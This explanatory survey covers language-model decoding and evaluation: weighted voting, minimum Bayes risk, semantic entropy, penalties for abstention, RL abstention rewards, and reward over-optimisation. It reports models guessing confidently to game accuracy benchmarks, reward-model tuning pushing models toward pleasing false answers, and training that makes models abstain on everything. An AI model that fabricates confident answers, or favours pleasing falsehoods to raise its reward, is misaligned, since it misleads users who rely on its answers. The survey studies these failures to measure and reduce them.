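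Haohui Yang, Jiaxing Sun and Xiujun Ma found this pattern in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the average share of correct reasoning from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the right answer went from leading its strongest competitor by 13.2 points on average to trailing it by 7.2.

They drew eight samples per question from each of three models with four to nine billion parameters. The benchmarks covered programming (BigCodeBench), competition mathematics (LiveAoPSBench) and university physics (PHYSICS). To sharpen the distribution, they reused these samples, weighting each by its sequence probability raised to the power α − 1. As the number of samples grows, the weighted answer shares approach those from sampling the power distribution directly. Programs have no short final answer to vote on, so for BigCodeBench they picked the winner using a weighted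 measure of similarity between programs. The table gives scores in per cent, with α = 4 for the power weights.

| Benchmark | Model | One sample | Plain vote | Power weights | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
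| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, including all six that used voting. The largest loss was 18.5 points, for Nemotron-4B in mathematics, where the weighted vote did worse than a single sample. A likely reason is that α = 4 cubes the probability ratios between samples. A sample whose log-probability is one unit higher gets about 20 times the weight, so the most probable sample often outweighs the other seven combined. The vote then becomes best-of-N with sequence probability as the score.

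Yang, Sun and Ma identify two causes. The first, which they call coverage mismatch, is that sharpening rewards each line of reasoning on its own, while a vote depends on the combined support for each answer. Both worked examples show this mismatch.

The second cause, dose mismatch, is that the same α changes some questions far more than others. If two lines of reasoning differ by 0.1 in log-probability, α = 4 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by only 1.35. If they differ by 5, it multiplies the ratio by more than three million. For α close to 1, the size of the change is approximately

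$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\log p).$$

The left side is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The right side contains the variance of the log-probabilities of the model's responses to the question, so the distribution moves much further when those log-probabilities are widely spread.

Their fix, SoftSat, addresses the second cause by replacing a sample's log-probability with its rank among the samples for the same question. It addresses the first by making the weight rise through the lower ranks and then level off. With eight samples and their settings, the top three each have the same weight, about 1.5 times that of the least probable sample.

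SoftSat beat the plain vote in five settings, tied in one and lost in three, and no difference was larger than 1.5 points. The mathematics and physics benchmarks have about 500 questions each, so a one-point difference is about five questions and could easily be due to chance. SoftSat avoids the large losses mainly by staying close to a plain vote.

These experiments only reweighted existing samples, so they did not test how well a vote works when all the samples come from a power sampler. Zenn and Geiping tested this with Power-SMC and the Qwen3 models. Accuracy was mostly higher than with ordinary self-consistency on MATH500, but lower on GPQA and MMLU. Sharpening before a vote can therefore help, but again it did so fairly consistently only in mathematics.

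Zenn and Geiping also compared a plain majority vote with one that weights each sample by its sequence probability. The weighted vote was less accurate in most cases for samples drawn at a low temperature, and there was no consistent difference for Power-SMC samples. This fits their finding that probability is a poor guide to correctness among answers to the same question. Another reason is that sampling already favours probable texts, so weighting by probability counts it twice. With plain sampling, the weighted vote estimates the answer shares at α = 2.

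Other measures of confidence have not done better. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. None was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases and was right in 56.3% of the others. For one Qwen3 model, final answers whose tokens had a high probability were more likely to be right with the reasoning mode off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability of the answer's tokens reflects how strongly the reasoning pointed to that answer.

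### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A vote needs answers that either match or differ, but two translations can differ in wording and still be nearly equivalent. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the exact match with a measure of similarity. It samples a set of texts *R* and picks the text *h*, usually from the same set, that is on average most similar to the others:

$$\hat h = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{y \in R} u(h, y).$$

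The function *u*, called the utility, determines how much one text counts toward another's score. In translation it is usually a metric that grades one translation against another. If *u* is 1 when two texts have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to self-consistency. If *u* is 1 only when two texts are identical, the method picks the most frequent string, which approaches the mode as the number of samples grows.

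In the "Il pleut" example, the most probable translation was the empty string, at 0.25. Let *u* be the share of words that two translations have in common in the same position, and let the empty string match only itself. The averages of *u* below use the exact probabilities instead of samples.

| Translation | Sequence probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| rain falls | 0.21 | 0.320 |
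| it rains | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| rain pours | 0.14 | 0.305 |
| it pours | 0.12 | 0.330 |
| it falls | 0.08 | 0.345 |

The empty string scores lowest because no other output resembles it. But "it falls" scores highest, although it is the least probable output and a poor translation. It shares "it" with two of the other translations and "falls" with a third, and the metric counts shared words regardless of meaning. A metric that treated the four translations about rain as equivalent would give each of them a score of 0.67, their combined probability.

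This is Goodhart's law with the metric as the proxy. A larger set of candidates gives the method more chances to select one that the metric overrates. If researchers then grade the output with the same metric, they may see an improvement that a human reader would not. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) studies this problem.

Comparing every pair of texts also takes a lot of computation. With 64 samples, the method needs 4,032 comparisons, each of which usually requires running a neural network. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai and Ariu, 2024) presents a method that compares each candidate with only a few others at first, discards the worse half, and repeats with more comparisons for the remaining candidates. This made decoding roughly four to eight times faster with a marginal loss of quality.

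In minimum Bayes risk decoding, by contrast, the evidence favours weighting samples by probability. In *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) removed duplicate samples and weighted each remaining text by its sequence probability. In translation, summarisation and image captioning, this worked better than counting how often each text was sampled, except when the model generated low-quality text.

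Their example has five samples. One sentence with a probability of 0.3 appears twice, another with 0.1 also appears twice, and a third with 0.1 appears once. Weighting the sentences by how often they appear gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their method weights them in proportion to the model's probabilities, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The two findings are compatible. When the same sentences come up repeatedly, removing duplicates prevents the double counting that affects a weighted vote. Long lines of reasoning almost never repeat word for word, so removing duplicates leaves most of the double counting in place. Jinnai and colleagues also note that weighting by probability brings back the bias towards short texts, which they correct by adjusting for length.

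### Semantic entropy

The spread of a model's answers can also show how uncertain the model is. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, measures this spread over meanings. The system samples several answers to a question and sorts them into groups. In the procedure described in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a second model compares each new answer with a representative of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), go in the same group.

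The semantic entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_{k} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k),$$

where *p*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) is the probability of group *k*. One can estimate it by adding up the sequence probabilities in the group or, as in *HalluScan* (2026), by taking the group's share of the samples. If a model gives one date in eight equally likely formats, the entropy over strings is 3 bits but the semantic entropy is zero. If it gives eight different dates with equal probability, both are 3 bits. A high value is a warning that the answer may be invented, as with the birthdays that a model has never seen.

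The estimate depends on which answers are sampled and how they are grouped. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that a small set of samples may miss plausible meanings, and that sorting answers into separate groups ignores degrees of similarity between them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models may vary their answers too little for the entropy to reflect their uncertainty.

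### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting and semantic entropy both treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right, so neither can detect an error that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these self-consistent errors. It reports that inconsistent errors are far less frequent in larger models, but that self-consistent errors stay as frequent or increase.

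A standard test of an error detector is how often it scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 50% is chance. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy scored 88% on the inconsistent errors in that study and 46% on the self-consistent ones, where all fifteen samples agreed with the greedy answer and were wrong. The low score follows almost directly from that definition, because when all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, and the detector cannot rank the error above any correct answer.

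Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more without making them more accurate on such questions. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations with low semantic entropy in Mistral models at a temperature of 1 and more at 0.5.

Reasoning can also make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes nothing else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with the mode on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, which is why voting did not become less useful overall. Agreement was still a good guide to correctness on average. With reasoning on, the smaller model's samples agreed more on a correctly answered MATH-500 question than on a wrongly answered one about 92% of the time.

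On harder questions, agreement can be much less reliable. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from separate runs by students who had not recorded the model version. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

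More samples from the same model cannot reveal a consistent error, but another model may help. Tan and colleagues observed that different models often make different self-consistent errors. They therefore trained a detector that also uses a second model's internal activations, which greatly improved detection of these errors in three model families. The approach should help least with popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are likely to share.

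## When the best guess scores better than admitting ignorance

Voting and minimum Bayes risk decoding always return an answer, however weak the evidence for it. The most probable date for the village church has only a 40% chance of being right. Someone who plans to carve the date on a plaque would rather hear "I don't know", but someone who can look it up might find the guess useful. The better response depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, yet most language model benchmarks score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know".

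### The threshold rule

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better than abstaining. A date with a 40% chance of being right earns an average of 0.4 points, and a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point.

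Kalai and colleagues propose a score that takes points off for errors. Each question comes with a confidence level *t* and an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above it. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The 40% date fares as follows.

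| *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 40% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The penalty affects only whether giving the best guess is expected to score better than admitting ignorance, not which date is the best guess.

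The same reasoning works for any three scores. If a right answer earns *r*, abstention earns *a* and a wrong answer earns *w*, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{r-w}.$$

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers. On a one-point question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalise errors or once did, including India's JEE for engineering students and earlier versions of the American SAT.

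### Benchmarks that give nothing for "I don't know"

There are many facts that a base model doesn't learn in pretraining and can only guess at. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, and one answers "I don't know" whenever it is unsure while the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on every test of accuracy, and developers compete on those scores.

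"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks, nine of which score each response as right or wrong and give no credit for abstention. These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications. Several of the nine also use a language model as the grader, which may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

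In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above 0.04 points per error, equivalent to a confidence threshold of only 4%, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, so either would have done better by never answering. That is a harsh way to judge them, since models taking SimpleQA are not told of any penalty.

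For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question. If a test hides its penalty, a model's level of caution has to be fixed in advance, and its ranking depends partly on the level its developer happened to choose. Stating the threshold makes it possible for one model to be the best at every threshold. Examiners can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as *t* rises and whether enough of its remaining answers are right.

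They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already report. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but a model that does well on one of them and loses points on dozens of accuracy tests still looks worse overall.

### Objections to the benchmark argument

If benchmark scoring encourages models to guess, it must do so indirectly, because developers are not supposed to train on benchmark questions. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But developers keep the training methods that raise benchmark scores, and they can use the same right-or-wrong grading as a reward in reinforcement learning. Neither the theorem about guessing nor the survey of ten benchmarks measures how strong this influence is. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions, accepting a two-point loss in accuracy, which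 suggests that a developer can resist the influence. Human raters who prefer confident answers may also teach models to guess.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes a similar case to Kalai and colleagues, comparing models to a schoolchild who fills in "C" whenever he doesn't know the answer. A commenter on the post correctly objects that this does not describe pretraining, which scores a model on its probabilities and never requires it to commit to a guess. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has done what its training rewards, and only the decoder picks a single date. The schoolchild comparison fits later training, where a grader scores complete answers.

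Another commenter points out that an assistant that replied "IDK" to everything would be perfectly reliable but useless. Users often do want a guess. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in ten seconds loses little if it fails, while a nurse who asks about a dose could do serious harm with a wrong number. The threshold rule can handle both cases, because setting *t* = 0 tells the model to guess. Choosing *t* is harder. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but that this is impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and users. They propose stating a threshold openly instead, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no place for a guess that comes with a warning.

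The case for penalties is also stronger for some of the nine benchmarks than for others, because some errors are harder to notice. Running the tests exposes a faulty SWE-bench patch, whereas an invented birthday looks the same as a real one.

### Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

If scoring matters, changing the reward during training should change how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tested this with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as an option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining. In the table below, the threshold column follows from the general formula, and the other columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after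 training.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The threshold rule explains much of this table. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is never the better choice when its reward is −0.5, and neither model abstained at that reward. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, Qwen became more selective, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from 61% to 82%.

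Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, but at 0.3 Granite abstained on every question. This was close to the best Granite could do. Always abstaining earns 0.30 per question, and Granite would have averaged about 0.32 if it had behaved as it did when abstention earned 0. A weak model gains little by answering when the threshold is strict. All the percentages are rough, because the test set contained only about 100 questions.

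The reward had no such effect on open-ended mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Untrained Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them, even when the prompt offered the option. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, so abstention stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They count this as a success because the untrained model had been wrong on 54%. But the model trained without the fine-tuning was right on 66% and wrong on 34%, so it was more reliable on the problems it attempted (66% against 57%). Abstentions mostly replaced right answers, which fell by 31 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by only 8.

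### Too little abstention or too much

In *KARL* (April 2026), Gao, Huang and colleagues compared rewards on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 of these questions. The binary reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The fixed three-way reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

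| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt allows abstention | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Both models stopped abstaining when trained with the binary reward, as the threshold rule predicts. This is the best evidence here for the incentive argument, although it doesn't show how often developers train on such a score. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, but Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because training also made it better at finding right answers.

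The fixed three-way reward cut errors sharply, but it also led both models to stop giving some right answers that they had given before training. Gao and colleagues trace this to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are always above average. Early in training, such groups far outnumber those that contain both abstentions and right answers. The model therefore learns to abstain in general before it learns which questions it can answer. In one run, it soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then had the same score, so none was above average and learning stopped.

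KARL, their alternative, sets the reward for each question separately. If at least one response in the group is right, abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining gets a reward of 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use the binary reward, which scores wrong answers and abstentions the same and so removes the early pressure to abstain. If all the questions use the binary reward in this stage, abstention disappears, and the second stage cannot bring it back because there are no abstentions left to reinforce, as with Granite on the mathematics problems.

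KARL kept more right answers than the fixed reward did, and the gain carried over to other subjects. On biomedical questions, Llama was right 55.8% of the time with no training, 39.0% after the fixed reward and 57.7% after KARL. KARL also cut its wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% after the fixed reward, but only to 62.5% after KARL.

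But the claim that the fixed reward causes too much abstention depends on the cost of an error. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score,

$$(1-U)(1-F) + U\,T,$$

where *T*, *F* and *U* are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This score gives zero to a model that always abstains and also to one that is always wrong, so it treats silence as harshly as constant error. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 point, KARL is slightly ahead for Llama (0.26 points per question against 0.23), but for Qwen the fixed reward is ahead (0.07 against 0.02). Qwen could answer only about a third of these questions correctly, so a 50% threshold should make it abstain on most of them. KARL asks for much less certainty. If a model is right in one of eight attempts at a question, KARL penalises it for abstaining.

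### Estimating the chance of being right

A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when *p* is below *t*, but no way to estimate *p*. One approach is to have it state a probability *q* that its answer is right and to score that statement with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true chance. The Brier score, for example, charges (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected charge is

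$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *q* = *p*. Stating 40% for the church date costs 0.24 on average, while stating 90% costs 0.49.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiply the rule's scores by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*. A model that states *q* answers at every threshold below *q*, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

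$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = \frac{y^2 - (q-y)^2}{2}.$$

For a given answer, the *q* with the best average score is therefore the one with the lowest average Brier penalty. The *y*² term matters when training also affects the answers themselves. A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With the *y*² term, that response still scores zero, but a right answer with full confidence scores half a point.

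In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared training the answering model with training a separate judge of its answers. They used Qwen3-14B and factual questions from TriviaQA. They rewarded the answering model using the rescaled threshold rule above, with *t* stated in the prompt, although one variant kept the penalty fixed. They ran four variants three times each, and none showed a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a developer with far more computing power could achieve.

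The separate judge, which they call a selector, worked better. They had the original model answer 2,000 questions four times each, then trained a copy of it to predict which of the 8,000 answers were right, using log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate, after a further calibration step, was above *t*. They compared it with a simpler filter that calibrates the probability the original model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true.

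At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the simple filter let through answers to 20.2% of the TriviaQA questions on average, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Per hundred questions, the selector let through about 26 right answers and the filter about 16, and each let through between four and five wrong ones.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It still beat the simple filter, but its average score was below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for NQ-Open, where its estimates were apparently too high. Their grading may explain part of the low score, because it accepted only exact matches with a list of answers and so rejected some valid wordings. A partial check by people did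 not overturn the TriviaQA result.

### The choice between answering and abstaining inside the model

A model's first token often settles whether it will answer or abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It defines a margin as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". When the margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

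Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or a set of documents that lacked the necessary information. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the margin partly distinguished the two kinds. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. In one example, the margin was 3.25, which made the likeliest opening of an answer about 26 times as probable as the likeliest opening of an abstention.

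Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that produce the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer, the components that make up these models, and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered. Those that favour answering act mainly in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

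A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and it produced 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. Some of the information about whether a question has an answer must therefore get lost on the way to the output. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. That description fits their questions, where the passage or the question itself gives a clue, but it may not fit a request for an obscure person's birthday, which looks just as answerable as a request for a famous person's. Mapping a finished network also doesn't show whether pretraining or later rewards produced the early tendency to answer.

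### Wrong answers and abstentions in recent models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from abstentions. According to second-hand figures on the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on at most 6%.

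The same source gives hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, so these two models were much more likely than GPT-5.5 to decline to answer when they did not have the right answer. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy and Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate would get the same accuracy score as GPT-5.5, even though it would be wrong on about 15% of the questions instead of 37%. If each error lost a point, it would score about 42 per hundred questions, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5. All three developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

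The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that larger models tended to hallucinate less on another benchmark. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Among Claude models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, and a single rate cannot show whether a model improved by learning more facts or by abstaining more often.

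Two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, did worse than comparable models on this benchmark, although they usually keep up with the best on others. The Decoder suspects that their developers tuned them for benchmark scores at the expense of reliability. The pattern fits the benchmark argument, but a gap in factual knowledge that the other benchmarks do not test would also produce it.

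## How optimising a learned reward first helps and then harms

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key to check responses against, so developers train a reward model on people's judgements and tune the language model to score higher on it. The answers usually improve at first, but if the tuning goes on for long enough, they can get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

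### Turning pairwise judgements into a score

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a base model on good example answers. For each prompt *x*, they draw two answers from this model and ask a person which is better. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer *y* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*) and the chance that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ is

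$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%.

The reward model learns to estimate these hidden rewards by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)), where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the person preferred and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one they rejected. The loss is high when the model gives the rejected answer the higher reward.

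This loss does not measure whether an answer is true. If people prefer a pleasing false answer to a true one 73% of the time, a reward model that accurately predicts their preferences scores the false answer one point higher. The compared answers also come from the model before tuning, so they provide little evidence about the unusual answers that tuning may produce.

### Maximising reward with a penalty for drift

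In the next stage, developers adjust the language model π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it, in nats if the logarithms are natural. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat, so a lower β means more optimisation pressure.

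The best possible π has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives *r* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

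Tuning multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, a score for how much raters approve of it. Each extra point of reward multiplies the answer's probability relative to other answers by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25.

Suppose a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.5, a pleasing false answer 0.1, and other wrong answers a total of 0.4. The reward is 1 for the true answer, 2 for the pleasing one and 0 for the rest.

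| β | True answer | Pleasing false answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no tuning) | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 54.4% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.7% | 57.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 91.5% | 0.1% |

As β falls, the true answer at first gains probability from the answers that raters like least. Its share peaks at 55.6%, at β = 1.44, and then declines as the pleasing but false answer gains probability. The false answer becomes more probable than the true one when *e*<sup>1/β</sup> exceeds 5, which happens once β falls below about 0.62. Greedy decoding then switches from always giving the true answer to always giving the false one (if each is a single token).

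Sharpening is a special case of the same formula. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, the optimum is π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which is the power distribution.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To detect over-optimisation, researchers have to measure the target as well as the proxy, but human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

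They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N. Best-of-N changes no parameters, but it still changes the distribution of outputs, and its KL divergence has a formula. Let *u* be the share of the model's outputs that a given output beats on the proxy. A single draw is equally likely to land at any *u* between 0 and 1, while the best of *N* has density *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Therefore

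$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 1.4 nats for *N* = 10, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The formula is exact when no two outputs tie. When ties are possible, as with short answers that recur, it is an upper bound (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* for fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

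$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

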